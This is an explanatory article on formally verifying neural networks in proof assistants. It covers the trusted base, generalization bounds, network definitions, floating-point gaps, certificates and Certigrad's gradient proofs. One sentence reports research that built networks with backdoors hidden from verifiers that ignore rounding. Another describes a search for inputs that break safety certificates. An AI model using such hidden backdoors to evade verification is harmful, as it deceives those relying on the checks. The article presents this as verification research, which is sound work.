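# Machine-checked proofs about neural networks and learning theory

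## What a machine-checked proof is, and what learning theory tries to prove

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, in enough detail that a program called a proof assistant can verify every step down to the rules of logic. People, and lately AI systems, use proof assistants to write definitions, theorems and proofs, and the program rejects any proof with a gap. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

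Machine learning came to proof assistants in 2017 with Selsam, Liang and Dill's *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, which described Certigrad, a system for computing gradients. Since then, researchers have used proof assistants to prove theorems about what networks compute, how they train and how well they do on new data. To judge those theorems, a reader needs to know what the computer checks and what learning theorists are trying to prove.

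### One small theorem

Lean is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians; Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while at Microsoft. A complete piece of mathematics in Lean can be this short:

```lean
inductive Num where
  | zero
  | next (n : Num)

def plus (a : Num) : Num → Num
  | .zero   => a
  | .next b => .next (plus a b)

theorem zero_plus (n : Num) : plus .zero n = n := by
  induction n with
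  | zero => rfl
  | next k ih => rw [plus, ih]
```

The top three lines define a natural number as either zero or the number after another natural number. The next lines define addition based on its second argument. Adding zero to a gives a, and adding the number after b gives the number after a + b. The line that starts with `theorem` contains the theorem's name and its statement, that 0 + n = n for every n. Everything after `by` is the proof.

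The theorem 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction, though it looks obvious. The definition of `plus` has cases only for the right argument, so it gives n + 0 = n directly but not 0 + n = n. The lecture notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* use this surprise to teach the whole method. The `induction` command splits the proof into two cases. When n is zero, both sides compute to zero, and `rfl` (for "reflexivity") completes the case. When n is k + 1, we may assume 0 + k = k, called `ih`, and must show 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. Rewriting with the definition of `plus` turns the left side into (0 + k) + 1, and rewriting with `ih` turns that into k + 1, which matches the right side.

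Commands such as `induction` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that build a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's core language. In that language every statement is a type, much as "integer" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the finished term's type, and Lean accepts the theorem if that type is the statement. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty term.

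Isabelle, which began at Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich, gets similar protection without storing proof terms, because only the kernel's rules of inference can create an object of the type "theorem". Isabelle/HOL is its version for higher-order logic. The other system that matters for machine learning is Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025. Its logic, like Lean's, belongs to the family known as the calculus of inductive constructions.

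Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean, lets people use existing theorems and definitions in new proofs instead of starting from zero and `next` each time. It dates from 2017 and, by Hales's count, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. In 2017, Selsam and colleagues still had to write their own mathematics library.

### What the check leaves to trust

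A passed check establishes that the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. The trusted base includes everything else that must be right for the theorem to mean what people think it means, some of which the kernel cannot check.

The largest item is the meaning of the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, since nobody could finish a proof. A misstatement that is easy to prove is worse. For example, a theorem that some network correctly labels every image that meets a certain condition has a trivial proof if no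 image meets the condition.

Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by Xena's count this was true of about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem. Reading a formal statement can also take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

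Lean's manual recommends a tool, comparator, that helps with part of this. A reader writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. A person still has to judge whether the trusted file has the right statement, which The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists among the remaining issues.

Axioms need the same care, because a single false one can make everything provable. Selsam and colleagues give the example of x/x = 1 without the condition x ≠ 0. It looks harmless, and yet

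0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

A false axiom such as 0 = 1 would let someone prove any theorem, including "this program is correct". Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary result uses at most three standard ones: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal in the quotient. Any other axiom on the list is worth checking. The list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because Lean treats a gap marked `sorry` as an axiom.

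A proof about a program also may not cover everything that happens when the program runs. The theorems about Certigrad concern real numbers of infinite precision, but the computer that trains a network uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and multiplies matrices with an outside library that nobody has proved correct. Selsam and colleagues concede that replacing real numbers with floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. The unproved code that a verified program depends on can also fail. In April 2026 the blog post *who watches the watchers* described how a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory overflow through a compression program verified in Lean. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the C code that the program runs on.

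The kernel is also a program, and in July 2026 it accepted a false theorem, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N with 3N + 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of type definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the bug was reported. An independent kernel, nanoda, had accepted the same proof because of an unrelated bug.

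Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) called stored proof terms a useless burden, and its author knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. The postmortem, two days later, partly answered this by reporting that an AI-assisted search had found more mistakes in the Lean kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Lean now ships with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, and so contains no contradiction. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) notes that this proof assumes the set theory is consistent, and that con-leche still depends on the compiler that builds it. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the people checking it turned to con-leche, as its creator, Breitner, recounts in *Riemann con leche*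 (2026).

For theorems about learning, kernel bugs are probably the smallest of these risks. Only code that bypassed Lean's normal front end could trigger the July bug, and someone honestly trying to prove a theorem is unlikely to write such code by accident. It is much easier to get a definition wrong or leave out a hypothesis.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. We write f_w(x) for its output on input x when the weights are w. A simple network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, replaces each negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Large networks repeat this kind of step many times.

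Training means choosing w from examples, each a pair of an input x and a desired output y. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is; for numerical outputs a common choice is the squared error (f_w(x) − y)². The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · (gradient of the loss at w),

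where η is the step size. Take a "network" with a single weight, f_w(x) = w·x, and a single example, x = 2 and y = 6. At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient there is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6. The prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64.

A low loss on the examples is not the aim, though. One could get a perfect score by storing every example in a table and guessing on everything else. With two equally common labels, and inputs that hardly ever repeat, the table would make no errors on the examples and be wrong about half the time afterwards. Learning theory separates these two numbers. Suppose that the examples come independently from some fixed, unknown distribution D, and let ℓ(h, (x, y)) be the loss of a function h on one example. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization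 Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, use definitions that, up to notation, are standard in the field:

- true error: L(h) = the average of ℓ(h, (x, y)) over the whole distribution D
- training error: L̂(h) = (1/m) · the sum of ℓ(h, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) over the m examples in the sample

The generalization gap, |L̂(h) − L(h)|, is the absolute difference between the training error and the true error. The training error can be computed from the sample, but the true error can't because D is unknown. Theorists therefore look for a generalization bound, a limit on the gap that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the sample.

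### The simplest generalization bound

For classification, let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Error is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and accuracy is one minus error. If we fix a function h before seeing any data, each example is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "right" with probability equal to h's true accuracy. Training accuracy is the fraction of tosses that come up right, and the question is how far it can be from the true accuracy.

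Hoeffding's inequality answers that. Let X₁, …, X_m be independent random variables with values between 0 and 1 and a common mean p. For every ε > 0,

Pr[ (X₁ + … + X_m)/m > p + ε ] ≤ exp(−2ε²m).

For any s > 0, the sum of the differences Xᵢ − p exceeds εm exactly when exp(s · sum) exceeds exp(sεm). The probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a positive threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold. Because the Xᵢ are independent, the average of the exponential is a product of m factors, and a calculus lemma, also due to Hoeffding, shows that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability that the sum exceeds εm is therefore at most exp(−sεm + s²m/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2ε²m).

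A trained network does not fit this setting, because the training procedure picks h after looking at the sample and tends to pick a function that scores higher on the sample than its true accuracy. For example, if 1,000 functions guess at random between two labels on 10,000 examples, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will typically score about 51.6%, and a learner would choose that one.

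The remedy is to control every candidate at once. Let H be a hypothesis class, the set of functions from which the learner picks, and suppose that H is finite and fixed in advance. For each h in H there is a bad event: the training accuracy of h exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each bad event to exp(−2ε²m). The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Adding up over H gives

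Pr[ some h in H has training accuracy > true accuracy + ε ] ≤ |H| · exp(−2ε²m).

If none of the bad events occurs, every function in H has a true error at most ε above its training error. The guarantee therefore holds however the learner chose its function, whether by gradient descent, exhaustive search or a guess.

With |H| = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the right side is 1,000 · exp(−20,000ε²). For a gap of three percentage points (ε = 0.03), this is about 0.000015, or one chance in 66,000. For two points it is 0.34, which is a weak guarantee, and for one point it is 135, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Setting the right side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for the gap gives ε = √(ln(|H|/δ)/(2m)), which is 2.2 points for δ = 5%. If the chosen function scores 95% on the sample, its true accuracy is therefore at least 92.7%, with 95% confidence.

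A single function fixed in advance would have a margin of 1.2 points, so choosing among a thousand adds one point. With a million functions the margin would still be only 2.9 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the class's size. For a network, even the logarithm can be too large. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can be any of 2³²⁰⁰⁰ functions, and on 10,000 examples the formula allows a gap of 1.05, when no gap can exceed 1. If the weights are real numbers, H is infinite and the formula gives no bound. Even the probability on the left is then undefined without a technical condition called measurability.

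The bound also depends on the examples being drawn independently from the same D as the network's later inputs. It limits only an average, so a function with a true accuracy of 99.9% can still be wrong on a particular input that somebody cares about.

The steps to formalise between a network and its behaviour are therefore the definition of the network, the gradient of its loss, the training that follows the gradient, the error on new data, and what the system does in use. The proof of the finite-class bound is so short because it doesn't involve the gradient or the training. Every theorem about a particular network depends on the network's definition, and a mistake there undermines all the later steps.

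## Defining a neural network inside a proof assistant

A network trained in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow consists of a program and a file of weights. To prove a theorem about it, someone must first define it as a mathematical object in the proof assistant's language. There are several ways to do this, and the choice strongly affects which theorems are easy to prove.

The same small network will serve as an example throughout. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

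z₁ = 2.7x₁ + 1, y₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.25, y₂ = max(0, z₂)

The function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU. It is an activation function, which a neuron applies to its weighted sum. The network and its numbers are an example from *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023).

### Neurons or layers

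Textbooks usually draw a network as a graph, with a vertex for each neuron and an arrow for each weight. The frameworks represent it as a sequence of layers, each with a matrix of weights, a list of biases (the constants 1 and 0.25 above) and an activation function. Brucker and Stell's *Formalizing Neural Networks* (2026) defines both versions in Isabelle/HOL. Their library, which grew out of a 2023 paper, covers feed-forward networks, in which values move from inputs to outputs without loops.

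Defining a network as a graph allows any wiring, but finding the output requires tracing the values neuron by neuron. Defining it as layers is less general but easier to work with. Aleksandrov and Völlinger, who chose layers for their own system, credit Brucker and Stell with showing that layers are better for verification.

Brucker and Stell wrote two variants of the layered version. One keeps the weights in lists, which Isabelle can compute with efficiently, and they recommend it for proving properties of a particular network. Isabelle unfolds the definitions until the output is an arithmetic expression, then tries to prove the desired inequality numerically, first with 15 bits of precision and then with 30, 60 and 120. The other variant uses vectors and matrices and is better for theorems about networks in general.

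Lipschitz continuity is one such general property. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. In the example network, suppose both inputs change by at most 0.01. Then z₁ changes by at most 0.027 and z₂ by at most 0.0101, and ReLU never makes a difference larger, so K = 2.7 works if a change is measured by its largest coordinate. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network that holds for every input. Such proofs can be long. In the April 2026 edition of the library, Brucker and Stell spend about 56 pages on Lipschitz continuity, roughly a quarter of the document.

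Lists are convenient, but a row of weights can be too short. When Isabelle multiplies two lists entry by entry, it ignores the leftover entries in the longer one, so a missing weight would change the network without causing an error. Theorems about lists therefore need extra conditions. One lemma that connects the list and matrix forms of a product has five, including that all the rows have the same length.

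Brucker and Stell proved that converting a network between lists and matrices preserves its consistency, and that the two variants compute the same outputs. They also proved that the graph and layered versions agree on every network that both can represent. People can therefore prove a general theorem about matrices and apply it to a particular network stored in lists.

The library defines over two dozen activation functions. Many of them contain the exponential eˣ, and these also have polynomial versions, which replace eˣ with 1 + x + x²/2 or a longer sum of the same kind. It matters which version a theorem is about, because their values can differ greatly. At v = 10, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) is 0.99995, but the version with the three-term polynomial is 1/42, or about 0.02.

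Even "the class that the network chooses" needs a rule for ties. The library has one definition that picks the first of two equal top scores and another that picks the last, so a theorem about one could fail for the other.

### Bringing in a trained network

TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, saves a network as a text file that describes the layers and a binary file that holds the weights. Brucker and Stell added a command to Isabelle that reads both files and produces a formal definition, so users don't have to type the weights into the proof assistant by hand.

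Brucker and Stell's Compass example has nine inputs, a layer of three neurons and a layer of four, with 46 weights and biases in all. Both layers have linear activations, which output the weighted sum unchanged, so the network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Isabelle can also handle more complex activations. They work through Compass as a graph, as layers represented with lists, and as layers represented with matrices. They also treat a second example, which classifies lines, in both layered forms.

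The import turns each weight into an exact fraction. In the printed definition of Compass, one weight appears as 0.04108836501836777 in the network's configuration and as 0.041088365 among the imported weights. Both decimals round to the same 32-bit number, but Isabelle treats them as real numbers, which are different. The network in the theorem therefore differs very slightly from the trained one, though this would rarely matter.

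Aleksandrov and Völlinger point out that users of the Isabelle import have to establish its correctness separately for each network. Their group's converter for ONNX, a file format for moving networks between frameworks, is written mostly in Coq, and its core has been proved correct.

### One function made of flat pieces

Aleksandrov and Völlinger's main result is a translation of an entire network into a single piecewise affine function. An affine function multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector. A piecewise affine function does this on each of finitely many polyhedra, each with its own matrix and vector. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. In Coq the function is a list of pieces, and evaluating it at x means finding a polyhedron that contains x and applying its matrix and vector.

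ReLU has two pieces, 0 where z ≤ 0 and z where z ≥ 0. Both regions include z = 0 because the definition allows only non-strict inequalities, which suit linear programming. Anyone who defines a function this way must therefore prove that the pieces agree wherever they overlap. This is easy for ReLU, since both pieces give 0 at z = 0. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 would fail because its pieces disagree at the jump.

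To translate the example network, Coq first places two copies of ReLU side by side and pairs each piece of one with each piece of the other. This gives four regions in terms of z₁ and z₂. Coq then substitutes the weighted sums, so that every inequality becomes an inequality about the inputs. For instance, z₁ ≤ 0 becomes 2.7x₁ ≤ −1, and z₂ ≤ 0 becomes x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≤ −0.25. The whole network is now this list:

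| Region | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7x₁ ≥ −1 and x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≥ −0.25 | 2.7x₁ + 1 | x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.25 |
| 2.7x₁ ≥ −1 and x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≤ −0.25 | 2.7x₁ + 1 | 0 |
| 2.7x₁ ≤ −1 and x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≥ −0.25 | 0 | x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.25 |
| 2.7x₁ ≤ −1 and x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≤ −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The input (−0.3, 0) lies in the second region, so the output is (0.19, 0).

In this form, many questions about the network become questions about linear inequalities. Suppose we want to prove that y₁ ≤ 1 whenever x₁ ≤ 0. In two of the regions y₁ is 0, and in the other two it is 2.7x₁ + 1, which is at most 1. Coq's `lra` tactic proves such inequalities automatically. Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose the representation with `lra` and outside solvers in mind, but left the encodings for future work.

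Each ReLU doubles the number of pieces, so a network with n of them gets 2ⁿ pieces, or 1,024 for ten neurons and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. Most of these pieces cover empty regions. If the network has two inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the plane along one line, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions. But the construction keeps the empty regions too, so the list is too long to write out even for one layer of 100 neurons.

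The correctness theorem states that the network and the translated function give the same output for every input in the function's domain. It would be true even if the domain were empty, so a separate proof has to show that the regions cover all the inputs of interest. The regions in the example do, because each z is either at most 0 or at least 0.

The Coq network type allows any function as a layer, which makes it more general than the ReLU-only type in MLCert, an earlier Coq system for proving error bounds. However, the translation fails on layers that are not piecewise affine, such as a sigmoid. The paper's only example network is the one above, with six weights and biases.

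### Shapes as types, and one graph for everything

The Coq system also puts the size of each layer into its type, so that Coq rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. TorchLean takes this much further. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, describe it as a framework in which people can write, train and verify networks inside Lean, with commands that look like PyTorch's. Its basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A simplified version of the definition is:

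```lean
inductive Shape where
  | scalar
  | dim (n : Nat) (s : Shape)

def Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type
  | .scalar  => α
  | .dim n s => Fin n → Tensor α s
```

In TorchLean, a tensor with the shape `scalar` is a single number. A tensor with the shape `dim n s` is a function that takes an index from 0 to n − 1 and returns a tensor of shape s. A 2-by-3 matrix is therefore two rows of three numbers, and no row can have a missing entry. Theorems don't need conditions about lengths, and proofs can use induction on the shape. Storing numbers as functions is slow, so TorchLean can convert a tensor into an ordinary array with the same contents when it has to compute.

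Checking shapes doesn't catch every mistake. Suppose we run the example network on two inputs at once, so that the results form a 2-by-2 array. The biases 1 and 0.25 belong to the two neurons, but a program could mistakenly add 1 to both outputs for the first input and 0.25 to both outputs for the second. The array has the same shape either way. TorchLean therefore also makes broadcasting, which means copying a small array to fit a larger one, an explicit step instead of an automatic one.

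TorchLean turns each supported program into a computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. Each node refers only to earlier nodes, so one can evaluate the graph in order and prove theorems about it by adding one node at a time. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute gradients (the next section covers the proof that these are correct) and prove bounds on the output. George and colleagues proved that the graph always gives the same result as the original program, but only for a restricted class of the programs that TorchLean accepts.

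The graph can't contain loops or branches that depend on the data, so a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, has to be unrolled to a fixed length. The graph can represent attention, the central operation in language models, and TorchLean's definition of attention includes the mask. The mask determines which earlier words the model can use at each position, and a mistake in it can give the model access to the words it is supposed to predict.

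### Why a theorem about real numbers can fail

The Isabelle and Coq networks use real numbers. A computer that runs a network usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 binary digits of precision. From 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) up to twice that, they can represent only even whole numbers. Consider a network with one neuron:

f(x) = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

Over the real numbers, f(x) = x whenever x is positive, so one can prove that f(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x between 0.5 and 1. On a computer with 32-bit numbers, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every such x, and f(x) is 0. The proof is correct for the function over the real numbers, but the computer runs a different function.

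*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that takes a network with a safety certificate over the real numbers and searches for a floating-point input that violates the certified property. The algorithm found such inputs, which invalidated the certificates. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Conversely, a verifier may report a counterexample that disappears when the network runs in floating point.

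TorchLean makes the type of number a parameter. The α in the definition of `Tensor` can stand for real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals, and the same network has a meaning for each. TorchLean has two models of 32-bit arithmetic. One reproduces the floating-point standard bit by bit, including infinities and the special value for invalid results. The other computes with real numbers and rounds after every step, which makes it easier to prove a bound on the total error. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree on the core arithmetic operations as long as no number overflows or becomes invalid.

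Lean also has fast built-in floating-point numbers, but code outside the logic carries out their operations. The kernel therefore can't verify properties of these numbers, and any theorem about them needs an extra assumption.

### Limits on the output over a whole region

A robustness theorem states that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. There are infinitely many small changes, so nobody can test them all. Interval arithmetic handles them all at once by computing a range for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. George and colleagues proved that, for the operations they support, the true value always lies within the computed range.

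Suppose the example network's outputs y₁ and y₂ are scores for two classes, and let x₁ vary between −0.3 and 0.3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Then z₁ lies between 0.19 and 1.81, and z₂ between −0.06 and 0.56. After ReLU, y₁ is at least 0.19 and y₂ is at most 0.56. The first class always scores higher, but these ranges overlap, so they don't prove it. The interval method bounds each score separately and ignores that both depend on the same x₁, which makes y₂ small when y₁ is small.

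A method called CROWN keeps track of the dependence. Instead of a range, it gives each node an upper and a lower limit that are affine functions of the input. For an affine layer these are exact. For a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, CROWN draws a straight line above the function. Here z₂ lies between −0.06 and 0.56, and the line through the two ends gives

y₂ ≤ (0.56/0.62) · (z₂ + 0.06) ≈ 0.903x₁ + 0.009x₂ + 0.28.

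Since z₁ is always positive in this region, y₁ is exactly 2.7x₁ + 1. Subtracting gives y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1.797x₁ − 0.009x₂ + 0.72, up to rounding. The right side is at least 0.17 throughout the region, so the first class always has the higher output there.

CROWN also needs a straight line below each uncertain ReLU, and the slope of that line can be chosen. A version called α-CROWN searches for slopes that make the final limits as tight as possible. The search program is complicated, but it can write its slopes and limits to a file, called a certificate, for Lean to check. Lean recomputes each node's limits from those of earlier nodes and rejects the certificate if the claimed limits are too tight. If this checker is correct, a bug in the search program can't make Lean accept false limits. George and colleagues have proved the checker correct for intervals, but for CROWN they have proved only some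 of the rules.

### What TorchLean has checked

The simplest experiment used a linear classifier, which is an easy case because it has no ReLUs. The classifier had 64 inputs and ten outputs, and it labelled 349 of 360 test images of handwritten digits correctly. Each image was 8 by 8 pixels. For 318 of them, a checker in Lean confirmed that changing each input by up to 0.02 could not alter the label. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

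The second experiment used fully connected networks for handwritten digits from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. George and colleagues took 30 properties and counted how many each method could establish:

| Where it ran | Method | Properties established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
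| outside tool, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| outside tool, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The 13 results from the outside tool become TorchLean results only if Lean checks the certificates. The six that Lean did establish come from running a carefully designed program, and the kernel has not checked them as theorems. To save time, the checker used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't reason about. A Python script also translated the networks and properties into a form that Lean could read, and nobody has proved that script correct.

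Exact 32-bit arithmetic is possible but very slow. In a third experiment, one network was a controller, which steers a physical system, and a second computed a kind of energy function that should fall as the system approaches its target. The task was to search for states where the function doesn't fall as it should. With networks of width 100 and the same starting weights, one step took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers, about 80,000 times as long. Nine of the ten candidate states had a positive loss in Python, compared with seven of ten in TorchLean.

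TorchLean has also run small examples of many other kinds of network, including a GPT-style language model and an image generator. These examples show that the framework can express such models, but they don't come with theorems about how the models behave.

### The file and the running program

Verification tools usually read a network from an ONNX file, but the network people use may run in PyTorch or another program. Cordeiro and colleagues write that most verification papers assume a result about the file also holds for the running program, and they argue that this assumption is often unjustified. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what its operations do. For convolution, a basic operation in image networks, the documentation says little more than that it takes an input and a filter and computes an output. A proof that a converter reads ONNX correctly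 can therefore only show that the converter agrees with someone's interpretation of the format.

The file also leaves out details that affect the result. ONNX doesn't specify the order of additions, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit numbers, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 is 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) is 1. A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order each time, and the software may choose a different algorithm for the same operation or merge two layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which running the same training on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%.

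TorchLean makes this gap explicit but doesn't close it. Lean can call GPU code for speed, but its kernel doesn't check that code. For example, George and colleagues proved that their formal version of FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, equals the ordinary definition, but the theorem doesn't cover the GPU program that computes attention. To apply a theorem to a deployed network, one has to assume that the hardware's arithmetic matches the 32-bit model, and TorchLean includes this assumption in the theorem's statement.

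## Proving that gradient code computes the right gradient

Training needs the gradient of the loss, and a mistake in the code that computes it can be hard to notice. The program still runs, and the loss may still fall, but more slowly. Noisy data, a poor choice of model or an unstable calculation can cause the same symptoms, and developers often blame those first. Selsam and colleagues describe a case in Theano, an early deep-learning framework, where one model's loss kept diverging midway through training. After various experiments, the Theano team agreed that an implementation error was the most likely cause, but as of 2017 nobody had found it.

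### A wrong derivative that leaves an impossible goal

Softplus is a smooth relative of ReLU, defined as log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). The specification in Lean is that, for every x, the program's output equals the derivative of softplus at x. A tactic then applies the rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials and sums, and this goal remains:

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

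The two sides of the equation agree only at x = 0, so nobody can finish the proof. The right side is what the program should have returned. Once the programmer corrects the code to return it, the same proof script succeeds. At x = π, the corrected program gives about 0.959, while the faulty one gave 0.041.

Selsam and colleagues' other introductory example is a piece of algebra done by hand. A developer needs the average of log p(x), where p is the density of the standard normal distribution and x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Since log p(x) = −x²/2 − ½ log 2π, and the average of x² is σ² + μ², the answer is

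−½ (σ² + μ² + log 2π).

The developer in the example writes σ² − μ² instead. At μ = σ = 1 the correct value is −1.919, and the faulty formula gives −0.919. Both look plausible, so the developer has to notice disappointing plots, rule out other explanations, and compare the formula with a simulation before looking for the wrong sign. A proof attempt in Lean would have got stuck at the faulty step.

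### Gradients of a random program

Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, a system that computes gradients for stochastic computation graphs. Each node in such a graph either computes a value from earlier nodes or draws a random number from a distribution that depends on earlier nodes. The loss is the sum of the values at the final nodes (the leaves), averaged over all the random draws.

As a small example, let θ be a weight, draw X from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let the cost be X². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the gradient is 2θ. However, a program can't get this by differentiating X² for the number it happened to draw, because θ affects only the distribution of X. A standard solution is to multiply the cost by the rate at which the log of the density changes with θ, which here is X − θ. If we write X = θ + Z, where Z is a standard normal number, then

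X²(X − θ) = θ²Z + 2θZ² + Z³.

Z and Z³ average to zero and Z² averages to 1, so the whole expression averages to 2θ. Each run returns a different number, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average is correct.

Testing code of this kind takes many samples. At θ = 1 the gradient is 2, but the individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 5.5. To check whether their average is off by 1%, a tester would need about 300,000 samples just to bring the standard error down to 0.5% of the gradient. The test would cover only one graph at one value of θ.

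Certigrad's main theorem covers every graph that meets four conditions. For a single weight, and with slightly simplified notation, the specification is:

```lean
def bprop_spec (bprop : ...) : Prop :=
  ∀ n (g : SCG n) (θ : ℝ),
    WellFormed g → GradsExist g θ →
    IntegralsExist g θ → CanDiffUnderInts g θ →
    E (g.to_dist θ) (fun xs => bprop g θ xs)
      = ∇ (fun t => E (g.to_dist t) (fun xs => cost g xs)) θ
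```

Here `g` is a graph with n nodes, `xs` is the list of values at those nodes in one run, and `E` averages over all runs. The last two lines state that the average output of backpropagation equals the gradient of the average cost. The actual system allows many weights and arrays of any shape.

### Where the four conditions came from

`WellFormed` requires every node to have its own identifier and every leaf to be a single number. `GradsExist` requires certain nodes, determined by the graph's structure, to be differentiable whatever the random draws are. Selsam and colleagues added both conditions to their first specification when they found they couldn't complete the proof without them.

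`IntegralsExist` requires the averages in the theorem to exist, which isn't guaranteed. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1, the cost 1/X has no finite average.

`CanDiffUnderInts` is the least obvious condition. The theorem is about the gradient of the average cost, but backpropagation differentiates the cost of each run and then averages the results. The two are usually equal, but not always. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the cost be (θ³/X²) · exp(−θ²/X). For every fixed X > 0, the derivative with respect to θ at θ = 0 is zero, so every run returns zero. But the average cost is θ · exp(−θ²), whose derivative at θ = 0 is 1, so the code gets the wrong gradient even if it differentiates every run correctly.

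Selsam and colleagues found the conditions on integrals late because they had deliberately left integrability conditions out of their axioms to make the first draft easier. This made the axioms unsound, and they finished the main proof using them. When they corrected the axioms, they found that the theorem also needed `IntegralsExist` and `CanDiffUnderInts`. Until then, Lean had accepted a proof of a specification that lacked these two conditions. Correcting the specification didn't lead to any changes in the program, and Selsam and colleagues concluded that they had already removed all the bugs. A proof from unsound axioms can be enough to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the theorem is true.

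A user still has to show that a particular model meets the four conditions. No algorithm can decide all of them for every graph, but most models meet them for simple reasons, so Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that looks for those reasons.

### Random numbers as mathematics and as code

The theorem is about averages, but the system also has to run, so Selsam and colleagues defined a type for random programs. A program of this type draws from a primitive distribution such as the normal, returns a fixed value, or passes the result of one random program to another.

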